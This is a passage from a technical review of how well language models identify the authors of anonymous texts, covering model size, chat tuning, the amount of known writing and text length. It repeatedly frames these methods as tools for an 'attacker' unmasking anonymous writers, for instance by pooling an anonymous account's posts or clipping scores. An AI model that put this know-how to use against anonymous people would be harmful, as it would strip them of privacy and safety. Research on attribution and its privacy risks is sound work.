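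The emails are the exception, because accuracy on them stays flat as models get larger. The test includes up to 1,795 emails, enough to make it unlikely that an eightfold increase in size adds more than about two points. Miralles-González and colleagues blame the noise in these very short texts, and a larger model can't help when a text contains too little evidence of who wrote it. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a different technique, which reduces each text to a list of numbers and looks for the most similar lists among about 21,800 texts. For texts of 11 to 100 tokens, a specialised model with 0.28 billion parameters put a text by the right author in its top five 21% of the time, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion did so 20% of the time. For texts of more than 500 tokens, the smaller model scored 42% and Llama 54%.

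### Why the slopes differ

Part of the contrast arises because a model that is right 52% of the time has more room to improve than one that is right 80% of the time. The difference is much smaller when measured by the percentage fall in errors. Llama 2's errors fell by 41% between 7 and 70 billion parameters, while OSST's fell by 38% on PAN18, 49% on PAN12 and 60% on PAN19 between 1 and 8 billion. However, Llama 3's errors with LogProb barely fell.

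The two series also cover different model sizes, and accuracy may climb quickly up to about 8 billion parameters and slowly after that. LogProb might do poorly with a 1-billion model, but nobody seems to have published those results. The verification results don't show a slowdown, since F1 rose by about 1.5 points per doubling from 1 to 8 billion parameters and 1.9 per doubling from 8 to 24 billion. But the last step also changes the model family from Llama to Mistral, so that gain can't be attributed to size alone.

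The tasks differ too. LogProb benefits from shared subject matter, which even a small model can exploit by raising the probability of words it has just seen. Picking up a style from OSST's single example probably requires a more capable model. Results on the Reddit collections fit this explanation fairly well. Going from 1 to 24 billion parameters raised F1 by about 4 points where topic varied freely, 13 where the collection partly controlled for it and 6 where the control was strictest. The collections with no control also started from higher scores. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a related problem, identifying which AI model wrote a text. Its method also compares likelihoods, but uses a small trained add-on for each possible source. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the larger models generally did better, by a much wider margin when the test texts differed from the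 training texts.

In theory, larger models may not identify writers more accurately. A larger model predicts nearly all text better, but attribution depends only on how much more the writer's own known text improves the prediction than other writers' texts do. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured how much better models predict the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and found about the same improvement in a tiny two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. If the benefit of a known text followed the same pattern, accuracy might hardly change with size. But that measure averages over all the ways context improves prediction, so a larger model could get the same total benefit from context and still distinguish between writers better.

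Model size does affect what a model takes from its context. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 0.1 to 13 billion parameters. The largest were four times as resistant as the smallest to false statements in their context, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens from it. Extra copying would help attribution when the token reflects a writer's habit, like "whilst", but harm it when the token only reflects the subject, like "regatta".

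### What chat and code training cost

Chat training lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 82% to 69% on reviews and from 84% to 68% on blogs. Over all eight comparisons, the base models were right in 83.5% of trials and the chat-trained models in 74.3%. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times, so the evidence for this effect is much stronger than the evidence that size affects the accuracy of base models.

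Chat tuning lowered accuracy by about 13 points on average in the smaller models and about 6 in the 70-billion-parameter models. Size therefore made more difference among the tuned models, though a gap this large between the two losses would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The tuned models' accuracy rose from 68.5% at 7 or 8 billion parameters to 80% at 70 billion, a gain that would arise by chance only about once in 5,000 times. But the small base models averaged 81%, so an attacker who had one would gain no accuracy by switching to a tuned chat model ten times its size.

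Training on computer code also lowered accuracy. Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on code, scored 71% on reviews at 7 billion parameters and 70% at 13 billion, compared with 80% and 84% for Llama 2. On blogs it lost only one point at 7 billion and four at 13 billion, which could easily be chance. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama scored 75% on reviews and 78% on blogs, below even the 7-billion Llama 2. Code follows stricter conventions than prose, so the extra training may have made the model less sensitive to prose writers' habits, but that wouldn't explain why accuracy fell so much more on reviews than on blogs.

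### Why tuning could weaken the link to authorship

Chat training usually includes a stage that makes highly rated answers more probable. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of this stage. Applied to a disputed text *u* and a prompt *k* that contains a candidate's known text, it reads

log P<sub>tuned</sub>(*u* | *k*) = log P<sub>base</sub>(*u* | *k*) + β*r*(*k*, *u*) − log Z(*k*)

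where *r* is the rating of *u* as a response to *k*, β is the strength of the training, and Z(*k*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The rating has nothing to do with who wrote the text. If it is the same whichever known text comes first, it cancels when the investigator compares candidates. But Z(*k*) doesn't cancel, because it is larger for a known text that makes highly rated continuations likely.

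Suppose training triples the weight of polished text relative to rough text. After Ben's polished known text, the base model gives polished prose a probability of 0.9, so Z is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 = 2.8. After Ann's rough known text, the probability is 0.1, so Z is 1.2. For every disputed text, the comparison then shifts by log(2.8/1.2), or 0.85 nats, in Ann's favour, whoever wrote it. This error can change the ranking because it varies with the known text. In practice, ratings depend on much more than polish and training doesn't reach the ideal result, so the errors are likely to be less regular.

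Experiments also suggest that tuned models adapt less to unfamiliar material in the prompt. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models a series of examples from one source and measured the log-probability of the next. In 144 comparisons on free text, the tuned model predicted significantly worse than its base version in 117 and better in only 2. Prompt format can't fully explain this, because they tried each tuned model with both plain and chat-style prompts and kept the better result. The tuned models could still learn from examples in general. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, their accuracy was higher than the base versions' in 8 of 24 comparisons and lower in 2. A worse log-probability doesn't by itself mean worse attribution, though, because a drop that is equal for every candidate writer cancels when the candidates are compared.

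Dierking and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly, using cultural values instead of writing style. They trained models to favour one side of a disagreement, such as individual choice over the interests of the group, and then told them to answer from the other side. The more training a model had received, the less often it succeeded, mainly because it could no longer identify which answer fitted the instruction. If the same is true of style, a model with a strong style of its own will respond less to a known text in someone else's style.

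Tuned models still seem to contain the information about authorship. Huang, Zhang and Cardie's technique uses a model's internal state rather than its output probabilities, and tuning hardly affects it. It placed an author's text in the top five 25.3% of the time with the base version of Llama 3.1 and 24.7% with the tuned version, and the tuned version was slightly better at verification. So tuning probably damages how the model converts its internal state into probabilities, which LogProb relies on.

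### Separating size from training

Models of different sizes often differ in their training as well. Meta trained Llama 3 on several times as much text as Llama 2, yet this had no clear effect on attribution. On reviews and blogs combined, the small base model improved from 79.5% to 83% between generations, while the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 88% to 83.5%. Both changes could be due to chance. Models of the same size can also differ considerably. The 1-billion-parameter Llama beat the Gemma of the same size by 11 points on PAN12, but by only 2 on PAN19.

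Larger models also tend to memorize more of their training text. Desai and colleagues showed that frontier models can name some authors from memory, so part of any gain on public reviews and blogs may come from having memorized the writers' text during training.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) controlled for training data by training several models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One was a conventional model with 3 billion parameters and 36 layers. Another had 28 distinct layers but ran some of them twice. The second model predicted text worse overall, but its predictions improved more over the course of a document. Parameter count alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model gains from context. A similar experiment for attribution could run LogProb on the Pythia models, which differ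 in size but share the same training data.

### Beyond 70 billion parameters

The largest model in any published LogProb test has 70 billion parameters, and the largest for OSST has 24 billion. Nobody seems to have repeated either test on the open-weight models of 2026. Miralles-González and colleagues say their hardware limited them and that larger models are needed to establish how accuracy changes with model size.

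Existing trends don't give a useful forecast for larger models. If another tenfold increase in size improved the odds of a correct answer as much as going from 7 to 70 billion parameters did for Llama 2, a 700-billion-parameter model would pick the right writer from ten candidates about 93% of the time. The same calculation for Llama 3 gives 84%. Neither estimate accounts for cases where the known text is untypical of its author, a problem that a better model may not be able to overcome.

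Chat training may also harm newer models more. On Sorensen and colleagues' task of predicting individuals' opinions, it lowered the average log-probability by 9 nats for Llama 3.1, compared with 39 for Gemma 3 and 42 for Qwen3. If chat training also harms attribution more in newer models, Hu and colleagues' comparisons understate how much accuracy an attacker would lose by using a recent model whose developer released only the chat version.

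## Does more known writing, or a longer context, help?

More known writing should help in theory, but nobody seems to have measured how much it helps LogProb or OSST. This depends on how much known writing a candidate has, how much of it the investigator puts into one input, and how much the model can take in. Each reviewer in IMDb62 has 1,000 reviews, or about 350,000 words. Hu and colleagues put one known review into each input. With the disputed review, this took about 930 tokens, less than a quarter of Llama 2's 4,096-token context window, so six more reviews by the same candidate would have fitted.

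A larger context window makes no difference unless the investigator has more text than a smaller window can hold. If the input is 930 tokens long, a model with a 128,000-token window receives no more evidence about the candidate than Llama 2 does.

In theory, more text helps because one short text is rarely enough to determine what kind of writer produced it. In the earlier example of Ann and Ben, this uncertainty reduced the ratio in Ann's favour from 100 to 3.9. A second known text from each, equally informative and independent of the first, would raise the ratio to about 14, and a third to 39. The ratio can't exceed 100, so additional texts eventually add little.

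### Joining the texts or averaging the scores

An investigator with several known texts per candidate can join them in one input, followed by the disputed text, or score the disputed text after each one separately and average the results. If *u* is the disputed text and *k*<sub>1</sub> to *k*<sub>n</sub> are the known texts, the two scores are

joined score = log P(*u* | *k*<sub>1</sub>, …, *k*<sub>n</sub>)

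average score = [log P(*u* | *k*<sub>1</sub>) + … + log P(*u* | *k*<sub>n</sub>)] / *n*

Older methods also either pool an author's texts or treat each text separately. Wang calls the first kind profile-based and the second instance-based. A system that combined both approaches came second in PAN's 2019 competition.

Joining and averaging can rank the candidates differently. Suppose the disputed text is humorous. One of Ann's known texts is serious and the other is humorous, while both of Ben's are mildly humorous. The table shows invented conditional gains in nats.

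| Candidate | After text 1 | After text 2 | Average | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 12 | 7 | 11.3 |
| Ben | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last column assumes that the model treats the disputed text as equally likely to resemble either known text. The disputed text's probability given both known texts is then the mean of its probabilities given each one, which for Ann gives log((*e*<sup>2</sup> + *e*<sup>12</sup>)/2) = 11.3. Ann therefore ranks first when the known texts are joined, although Ben ranks first when the two separate scores are averaged.

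If Ann is the author, averaging has lowered her score because she writes in more than one tone. But the 12 nats might come from a coincidence of subject, for example if her second text reviews another film about the same lawyer. Joining the texts would then give that coincidence nearly full weight, while averaging would give it half.

A more basic limitation of averaging is that the model is never given two known texts at once, so it can't combine clues from them. Suppose one of Ann's texts contains "whilst", the other has two spaces after every full stop, and the disputed text has both habits. If each habit adds 3 nats when it appears in the input, each separate run gains 3 nats and so does the average, while an input that joins the two texts could gain 6.

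Repetition across texts is also evidence. Suppose 1% of reviewers open every review with a question and the rest open one in ten that way. After one known review that opens with a question, the probability that the next one will too rises from 11% to 18%, a gain of 0.5 nats. After three such reviews in one input, it rises to 92%, a gain of 2.1 nats. Averaging separate runs that each contain one of these reviews would leave the gain at 0.5 nats, whether there were three runs or thirty.

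Averaging reduces the effect of untypical texts and chance matches. If these shift each score by about 3 nats in a random direction, the average over seven texts shifts by only about 1.1. Averaging also doesn't depend on the order of the texts, while joining them probably does.

A compromise is to score each known text separately but average the probabilities instead of their logarithms. In the table, this gives Ann 11.3, the same as joining the texts. But it still can't combine clues, and in practice it comes close to taking each candidate's best score, so a candidate with fifty known texts has fifty chances of a lucky match.

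### When candidates have different amounts of writing

Unequal amounts of known writing can bias either method. Suppose the true author's average score is 5 nats above a wrong candidate's typical score, and scores conditioned on a single known text have a standard deviation of 4 nats. A wrong candidate with only one known text has about an 11% chance of beating the true author. With sixteen known texts, the standard deviation of the candidate's average falls to 1 nat and the chance is below one in a million. If most candidates have many known texts and a few have only one, most false accusations will be against those few.

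Joining each candidate's known texts into one input probably favours the candidates with the most writing. Any film review helps the model predict the next one, whoever wrote it, so a candidate with twenty reviews in the input has an advantage over a candidate with one. The simplest remedy is to use the same amount of text for everyone, even if that means discarding some.

### What the main experiments did

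Hu and colleagues' trials allow *n* known texts per candidate, but every LogProb result they report uses one. They acknowledge that the method might not adapt well when a lot of data is available. Habib and colleagues also used one sample per candidate when they compared ways of describing authors to a model, although they say that several would ideally give a more robust picture.

Miralles-González and colleagues averaged OSST scores over two known texts per candidate for PAN12, seven for PAN18 and PAN19, and between one and fifty for the PAN11 emails. They cut the PAN18, PAN19 and PAN11 texts to at most 384 tokens each. Seven known texts could therefore supply up to 2,688 tokens of a candidate's writing, but each run included at most 384 of them, plus their paraphrase. With the disputed text and its paraphrase added, an input would normally stay below about 1,600 tokens.

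The results can't show whether seven texts are better than two. Accuracy was higher on PAN19 than on PAN12, but the collections also differ in authors, kind of fiction and number of candidates. The emails had the most known texts for some candidates and by far the lowest accuracy. To isolate the effect, someone would have to test the same collection with one known text, then two, and so on.

### Indirect evidence from other methods

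Other methods of attribution clearly benefit from more known writing. *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks* (Segarra, Eisen and Ribeiro, 2014) measured this on 21 nineteenth-century novelists. The method counts how often one grammatical word, such as "of" or "but", occurs soon after another in the same sentence. It adds up these counts over a candidate's known texts to form a profile, then finds the profile closest to the disputed text. The table shows the accuracy with ten candidates.

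| Length of disputed text | 10,000 known words | 20,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 35% | 41% | 48% | 55% |
| 5,000 words | 56% | 69% | 75% | 85% |
| 25,000 words | 70% | 83% | 91% | 94% |

Each figure comes from at least 600 attributions, so its standard error is at most about two percentage points. Segarra and colleagues see little benefit in going beyond 100,000 words. With only two candidates, accuracy on the longest texts improved little beyond 30,000 words.

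A language model should need far less known writing than the networks do. A network usually has around 60 words, which makes 3,600 possible pairs, and how often a candidate uses each pair has to be estimated from that person's writing alone. A language model has already learned how these words normally combine, so it only has to estimate how the candidate differs. Hu and colleagues' 85% accuracy with a single review of about 350 words fits this explanation, although subject matter may have helped and film reviewers may be easier to tell apart than novelists. The benefit of more text could therefore level off after a few thousand words instead of 100,000, but that is a guess.

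Wang reports a study by Shrestha and colleagues that tested two trained systems on tweets by 50 people. With 50 known tweets per person, the systems were 51% and 54% accurate. With 1,000, they reached 71% and 76%, a gain of about five percentage points for each doubling. Twitter limited tweets to 140 characters at the time, so 50 of them contain at most about 1,200 words, or the length of three to four film reviews.

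Gains shrank faster with scientific papers. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review* (2022), Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues trained a classifier on the text and reference lists of papers by 226 authors. Its accuracy was 62.5% with 25 papers per author, 71.4% with 50, 75.1% with 100 and 76.6% with 200. These paper counts include the 20% they set aside for testing.

Results from trained systems overstate how much known writing would help a frozen model, because every extra text is also extra training data. When Bauersfeld and colleagues compared authors with similar numbers of papers, a classifier trained on 2,070 authors identified them more accurately than one trained on 226, although it had nine times as many names to choose from. It had evidently learned something from other people's papers about how to tell researchers apart, a benefit LogProb wouldn't get because its model is frozen.

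In the same study, Bauersfeld and colleagues compared averaging with joining, but for the disputed paper rather than the known texts. Their classifier read each paper in pieces of up to 512 tokens, and they averaged its outputs. They also tried a network that could read 4,096 tokens at once, and found no noticeable improvement. This suggests that most of the evidence was visible within short passages, and that reading passages together added little. However, both networks were much weaker than current language models.

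### Models that read a person's earlier posts

Some researchers have given language models a person's earlier posts to help them predict later ones, which is close to what LogProb does. Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, estimated that the average Twitter user's posts came to more than 12,000 tokens, while GPT-2 could take in only 1,024. They built HaRT, a modified GPT-2 that reads a person's posts in blocks of 1,024 tokens and passes a summary of the earlier blocks to the next. They trained it on posts by 96,000 people.

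On posts by new people, HaRT's perplexity was 26.1, compared with 48.5 for an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same posts as HaRT, but one at a time. The difference is 0.62 nats per token, or 31 nats over a 50-token post, which is five times the gap between the two candidates in the Vergès case. HaRT's perplexity fell a lot when the history grew from two blocks to four, and less when it grew from four to eight.

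This is not the same as 31 nats of evidence about who wrote the post, because HaRT might have predicted nearly as well after a stranger's posts, which would also have shown it what social media posts look like. Soni and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also varied the length of the history during training, so the versions with longer histories had more text to learn from. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) applies the idea to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but also trains either the model or a classifier that uses its output.

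Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a frozen model in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*. They gave the chat version of Llama 3.1, also with 8 billion parameters, up to 29 of a person's earlier replies to posts and had it write that person's next reply. The released model's performance stabilized after about five earlier replies. When the model had been trained on the histories of 3,800 other people, its word choice kept getting closer to the real reply as the number of earlier replies rose to 29.

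A frozen model may therefore gain little from texts beyond the first few, even when they contain useful information. The evidence is weak because Schwager and colleagues compared the wording of generated replies, which could easily miss a small change in the probability of the real reply. Chat training may also have made the model less responsive to a person's style. Five social media replies contain much less text than five film reviews, so the figure of five can't be applied to reviews.

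If the known texts don't fit in the window, an investigator could have a model describe the candidate's style from them, but this seems to lose information. Schwager and colleagues got better predictions from people's replies than from short biographies based on those replies. Habib and colleagues found that descriptions of style were much shorter than writing samples but gave less accurate attributions.

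### Why more text may not help

Even a large amount of known writing may help very little if it is a different kind from the anonymous text. Wang describes a study of nine authors who wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese. Classifiers worked well within either kind of writing, but those trained on the classical texts did little better than chance on the vernacular ones. An investigator might learn more about whether a candidate wrote an anonymous forum post from three of that person's text messages than from all of their academic papers.

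A few suitable texts can make a large difference. Bischoff and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when fan-fiction authors changed fictional worlds. When the training data included a few of each author's stories from the new world and the system masked the less common words, accuracy fell by less than four percentage points.

Variety of subject helps too, even when the amount of text stays the same. Wang reports that Sapkota and colleagues trained classifiers on four documents per author and tested them on a topic absent from the training documents. Training on several topics gave better results than training on one in all 24 comparisons, and in one comparison it raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.4%. A habit that appears in texts about both sailing and cookery is more likely to come from the writer than from the subject.

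Old texts can be misleading because people's writing changes, as Kiefer and colleagues found with German reviews. Wang cites a study of six French novelists in which a verification system gave an average probability of 0.949 that two novels had the same author if they appeared within a year of each other, and 0.811 if they appeared fifteen years apart.

Averaging is particularly vulnerable to such texts. Suppose the true author has one recent text that gives a gain of 6 nats and four old ones that give 1 nat each. The recent text alone would score higher than a rival whose texts all give 3 nats, but the average over all five is only 2, so the rival ranks higher. With a joined input, the model could in principle rely mostly on the recent text. But Soni and colleagues warn that a longer history also makes important signals more likely to be lost among less important text.

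It therefore makes sense to choose known texts that match the disputed one in genre and date but cover several subjects. The investigator has to apply the same rule to every candidate. Picking the best-matching texts for the main suspect and random texts for everyone else would raise the suspect's score whether or not the suspect wrote the disputed text.

### An experiment that would settle the question

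A direct test would use one frozen base model and a group of people who have each written at least 33 texts of similar length and kind. One text per person would serve as a disputed text. The researchers would calculate both the joined score and the average score for each disputed text with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 known texts per candidate, adding new texts to the earlier ones each time. With texts of 300 tokens, the longest input would be about 10,000 tokens, which many current models can handle.

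If joining the known texts in one context kept improving results after averaging scores from separate texts had levelled off, the model would probably be combining clues from different texts. If both methods improved together, extra texts would mainly be reducing the effect of unrepresentative ones.

Two additional tests would separate the effect of more known writing from the effect of a longer input. The first would add other people's texts, labelled as such, to the candidate's writing so that every input had the same length. Any improvement would then come from having more of the candidate's writing. The second would keep the candidate's writing the same and increase the amount of other people's text, which would show how much irrelevant text hurts identification.

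The texts should be new to the model, and their writers should have published little online. With a well-known writer, extra known texts might simply help the model recognise someone whose work was in its training data.

A few hundred disputed texts could be enough for the test. Suppose going from one known text to eight raised accuracy from 85% to 90%, with 7% of disputed texts changing from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 280 disputed texts if they used the same ones in both conditions, or about 680 per condition if they used different ones.

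## How long must the disputed text be?

In published tests, the length needed for useful accuracy ranges from a few dozen tokens to several thousand words, depending on the method, the kind of text and the candidate authors. A simple statistical model explains why longer texts are easier to attribute, and comparing it with the measured results shows what it leaves out.

### Why length helps

At each token of the disputed text, take the log-probability after the true author's known text and subtract the log-probability after a rival's. The sum of these differences is the true author's lead. Suppose the tokens give roughly independent evidence, and the differences have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. Over *n* tokens, the expected lead is *n*μ and its standard deviation is σ√*n*, so

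expected lead / standard deviation = (μ/σ) × √*n*

Making the text four times as long doubles this ratio. The table is based on a mean of 0.02 nats per token, a standard deviation of 0.4, and a bell-curve distribution for the lead.

| Tokens | Expected lead | Standard deviation | Right one of two candidates wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8 nats | 2.5 nats | 62% |
| 300 | 6 nats | 6.9 nats | 81% |
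| 1,200 | 24 nats | 13.9 nats | 96% |

Both inputs are assumptions. The mean is close to the 0.019 nats per word in the Vergès case, which is a single example, and the standard deviation is a guess.

Real texts probably contain more evidence than these inputs imply. With nine equally plausible rivals instead of one, the same inputs would put the true author first about 41% of the time at 300 tokens and 80% at 1,200. Hu and colleagues achieved 85% among ten reviewers with reviews of about 465 tokens. Matching that would require a mean of about 0.09 standard deviations per token instead of 0.05.

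*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proves a related result for text that a language model generates, where each token depends on the ones before it. The average log-probability per token tends to stay close to a value that an investigator can calculate. The theorem limits the chance of a large deviation, and this limit depends most on the length of the text and the size of the deviation. The theorem doesn't cover human writers, but it shows that averages can stabilize even when tokens aren't independent.

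### Why the real gain is slower

Tokens in a real text often give overlapping evidence, as they did in the *Federalist* papers. If correlations between tokens double the variance of the lead, 1,200 tokens provide only as much evidence as 600 independent ones, and accuracy in the two-candidate example falls from 96% to 89%.

A longer text also can't correct an error that affects all of it. The true author's known text may not be typical of their writing, or another candidate's may share the disputed text's subject. If such problems make the mean lead vary between cases with a standard deviation of 0.015 nats per token, accuracy is 77% at 300 tokens and 85% at 1,200, and it never exceeds 91% at any length. In the cases that remain wrong, more text makes the wrong answer look more certain.

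Conditioning has a further limit of its own, because the model's predictions adapt to the disputed text as well as to the known text. By the end of a 350-word disputed review, the review has given the model about as much of the anonymous writer's prose as a typical known review would, so the known text improves the predictions less. In the earlier example of Ann and Ben, uncertainty about the known texts reduced the ratio from 100 to 3.9. If the disputed text were long enough to be a million times as probable coming from Ann as from Ben, the ratio of scores would still be only 4.

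The model's errors add up over the whole text, so an attacker with a very long disputed text might do better to split it into pieces, score each piece directly after the known text, and add the scores.

### A few tokens can dominate the total

The same mean and standard deviation can describe very different texts. Suppose 99% of tokens give no evidence, 0.75% favour the true author by 4 nats and 0.25% favour the rival by 4 nats. The mean is again 0.02 and the standard deviation 0.4. A 300-token text would contain about three informative tokens. A 40-token text would have a 67% chance of containing none, in which case it would give no evidence for either author.

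Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2024), in *ALMs*, explain how a single word can be strong evidence of authorship. The word "baseball" reveals little about who wrote a text about baseball, but in a text about something else it would be very surprising from most writers and much less so from someone who often uses baseball metaphors. In the later version of the study, Huang and colleagues found that content words, especially nouns, provided more evidence of authorship per word than grammatical words like "of".

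Short texts are therefore more vulnerable to coincidence. In the sailing example, the word "spinnaker" added 4.6 nats to Ben's score, while the true author's expected lead is 6 nats over 300 tokens and only 0.8 nats over 40.

*Who's Behind the Text?* limits the influence of such tokens in its 2026 method for identifying which AI model wrote a text. At each token, the method compares the probability under one possible source with the probability under every other source, and clips each ratio at 1. The score of source *k* at token *t* is

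*r*<sub>k,t</sub> = ∏<sub>j≠k</sub> min(*p*<sub>k,t</sub> / *p*<sub>j,t</sub>, 1)<sup>1/T</sup>

where *p*<sub>k,t</sub> is the token's probability under source *k*, the product runs over all the other sources, and *T* sets how quickly the score drops when another source predicts the token better. The method averages the scores over all the tokens and over four values of *T* (1, 2, 4 and 8), then picks the source with the highest average.

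Every score lies between 0 and 1, so one extreme token can't outweigh hundreds of others. Suppose one token is 100 times as probable under one source as under another, and a second token is only twice as probable. The first token counts 6.6 times as much as the second in a sum of log-probabilities, but about 2.9 times as much with clipping.

Clipping raised accuracy from 78.2% to 82.8% when the texts came from newer versions of the AI models than the method was trained on, and from 67.0% to 72.1% when the kind of text also changed. When the versions stayed the same, clipping changed accuracy by less than 0.7 percentage points.

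An attacker could clip LogProb scores in the same way, since clipping requires only each token's probability. Clipping would reduce the damage from a rare word that appears by chance, such as "spinnaker", but it would also weaken the evidence from a writer's unusual habits. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is larger for human authors.

### Blogs and news

Huang, Murakami and Grieve measured the effect of text length most directly, using a related method that trains a separate copy of GPT-2 on each candidate's writing. They cut the disputed texts to different lengths and tried to pick each text's author from 50 candidates. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

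| Accuracy | Blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 tokens | 70 tokens |
| 70% | 40 tokens | 400 tokens |

With full-length texts, accuracy was 83.6% on the blogs, where texts averaged 122 tokens, and 74.9% on the news articles, which averaged 506. Accuracy fell quickly as texts were shortened below about 50 tokens.

These curves are much flatter than the simple model predicts. If tokens were independent and all authors equally easy to tell apart, raising accuracy from 60% to 70% among 50 candidates would take only about a quarter more text. It took twice as much on the blogs and nearly six times as much on the news, probably because some texts are easy to attribute from a sentence or two while others remain difficult at any length.

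Results for individual writers support this. Huang and colleagues correctly attributed 99.5% of one blogger's posts, which averaged 79 tokens, but only 14% of one journalist's articles, which averaged 731 tokens. The journalist may write much like a colleague or cover the same stories.

The gap between blogs and news also comes from the amount of known writing. The collections contain about 1,300 texts per blogger and 100 per journalist, so the models had much more to learn from on the blogs. More known writing can partly make up for a short disputed text. In Segarra and colleagues' experiments with novelists, a 1,000-word disputed text with 100,000 known words per candidate was about as easy to attribute as a 5,000-word text with 10,000 known words per candidate.

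Methods that count common words need far more text than these language models did. Wang cites a study by Eder which found that reliable attribution requires at least about 5,000 words for English novels and 2,500 for Latin prose. At 1,000 words, more than 60% of attributions were wrong. Counting methods need more text because a word's frequency is hard to estimate until the word has occurred many times, whereas a language model can get some evidence from a single occurrence.

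### German posts and a multilingual benchmark

*GerAV* tested authorship verification on pairs of German tweets and Reddit posts. F1 among the comparison systems rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1.00 at 900. Half of the pairs had the same author, so always answering "same author" would score 0.67, which makes the 0.78 less impressive than it looks.

The rise also combines the effect of a longer disputed text with that of more known writing. Most of the short texts are tweets and single Reddit posts, which average 34 and about 70 words. Many of the long texts are several posts by one user joined together, and in those pairs both texts are long. Joined posts also cover several subjects, which probably makes them more informative than a single post of the same length. An attacker who is sure that one person wrote thirty short posts on an anonymous account can likewise treat them as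 one longer text.

Longer disputed texts didn't help every system. A Gemma model trained on a mixture of short and long examples stopped improving at about 500 words and then got slightly worse. A version trained only on joined posts overtook it at about 100 words.

*AuthBench*, published in September 2026, sorts texts into four bands by length. For each band, the table shows how often Huang and colleagues' similarity search returned a text by the right author in the top five. The last column gives the lowest equal error rate of any model in verification. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

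| Tokens | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Multilingual E5, 0.28 billion | Lowest equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 13.5% | 18.7% | 10.4% |
| 11–100 | 20.2% | 21.3% | 7.8% |
| 101–500 | 43.9% | 37.6% | 6.0% |
| Over 500 | 54.3% | 41.7% | 4.8% |

Llama's success rate rises most between the second and third bands, where it more than doubles. On texts of up to ten tokens, a simple comparison of letter sequences reached 15.7%, better than Llama, so a large model seems to have little advantage on texts this short.

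Huang and colleagues warn that length, language and genre overlap in their data. The best model for each genre succeeded on 84% of research papers but only 9% of media reviews. If the long texts include more papers and fewer reviews, genre explains part of the apparent effect of length.

### Has anyone measured this for a frozen, conditioned model?

Nobody seems to have published how LogProb's accuracy changes with the length of the disputed text. Hu and colleagues used whole reviews and blog posts and did not vary their length. Miralles-González and colleagues got poor OSST results on very short emails, but the emails were also noisier and had more candidate authors, so the results don't isolate the effect of length.

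The closest result for a frozen model comes from *GerAV*, which gave Gemma 3 both texts and asked whether the same person wrote them. Of the systems whose curves it plots, Gemma had the lowest F1 on the shortest texts and improved the most as length increased. This suggests that a frozen model can use the extra text. However, the test used the model's "yes" or "no" answer rather than the probability of the disputed text, so we can't use it to set a minimum length for LogProb.

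The missing curve of accuracy against text length would take almost no extra work to produce, because the first 50 tokens of a disputed text get the same score whether or not the rest follows. An investigator could run each full text once, add up the log-probabilities to 50, 100 and 200 tokens, and see which candidate scored highest at each length.

That experiment would show how accuracy changes as a review gets longer, but not how accurate the method is on messages that are short to begin with. Wang cites research by Schwartz and colleagues in which sentence length varied less than a third as much in tweets as in other web prose. This makes the first 40 tokens of a film review a poor substitute for a 40-token tweet, so the test would also need real short messages.

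## How does it compare with other ways of using the same texts?

An investigator with the same known texts could instead train a model on each candidate's writing, ask a chat model who wrote the disputed text, or turn every text into a list of numbers and look for the closest match. Training probably works best when each candidate has written a great deal. Conditioning a frozen model has the best published results when each candidate has only a few known texts, although recent chat models may now do as well. Almost every comparison between these methods is uneven, because researchers used different writers, different amounts of known writing or models of very different sizes.

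### Training a model on each candidate

Compression programs were used in a similar way long before large language models. Prediction by partial matching (PPM) estimates the probability of each character from the few characters before it, and a character with probability *p* takes up −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits in the compressed file. An investigator can train the program on Ann's writing and compress the disputed text, then start again with Ben's writing and compress the same text. The more likely author is the one whose writing gives the smaller file. This is the same log-probability comparison in different units, made with a much weaker model.

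Huang, Murakami and Grieve replaced the compressor with GPT-2. They trained a separate copy, which they call an authorial language model, for each candidate and picked the candidate whose copy gave the lowest perplexity on the anonymous text. The table compares the accuracies in their 2024 preprint with earlier results on the same two collections, each with 50 authors.

| Method | Blogs50 | CCAT50 (news) |
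|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2 per author | 83.6% | 74.9% |
| Classifier using short character and word sequences (n-grams) | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| BERT classifier | 75.0% | 65.7% |
| PPM compression | 72.2% | 69.4% |
| One shared model with an added part per author | – | 63.4% |

This is one of the fairer comparisons in the field, since all the systems had the same authors and large amounts of training text. The per-author models lead by almost nine points on blogs but come slightly behind the n-gram classifier on news. They probably fall behind on news partly because the GPT-2 copies had about 50,000 tokens per journalist, compared with 162,000 per blogger. Journalists also tend to cover the same subjects repeatedly, and an n-gram classifier can easily use recurring names.

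The shared model came last on the news articles. Huang, Murakami and Grieve concluded that authors vary in ways too complex for a single language model to capture. The LogProb results count against that conclusion, because they come from a single frozen model with a different known text in its input each time. The preprint itself had suggested trying something like this with Llama 2.

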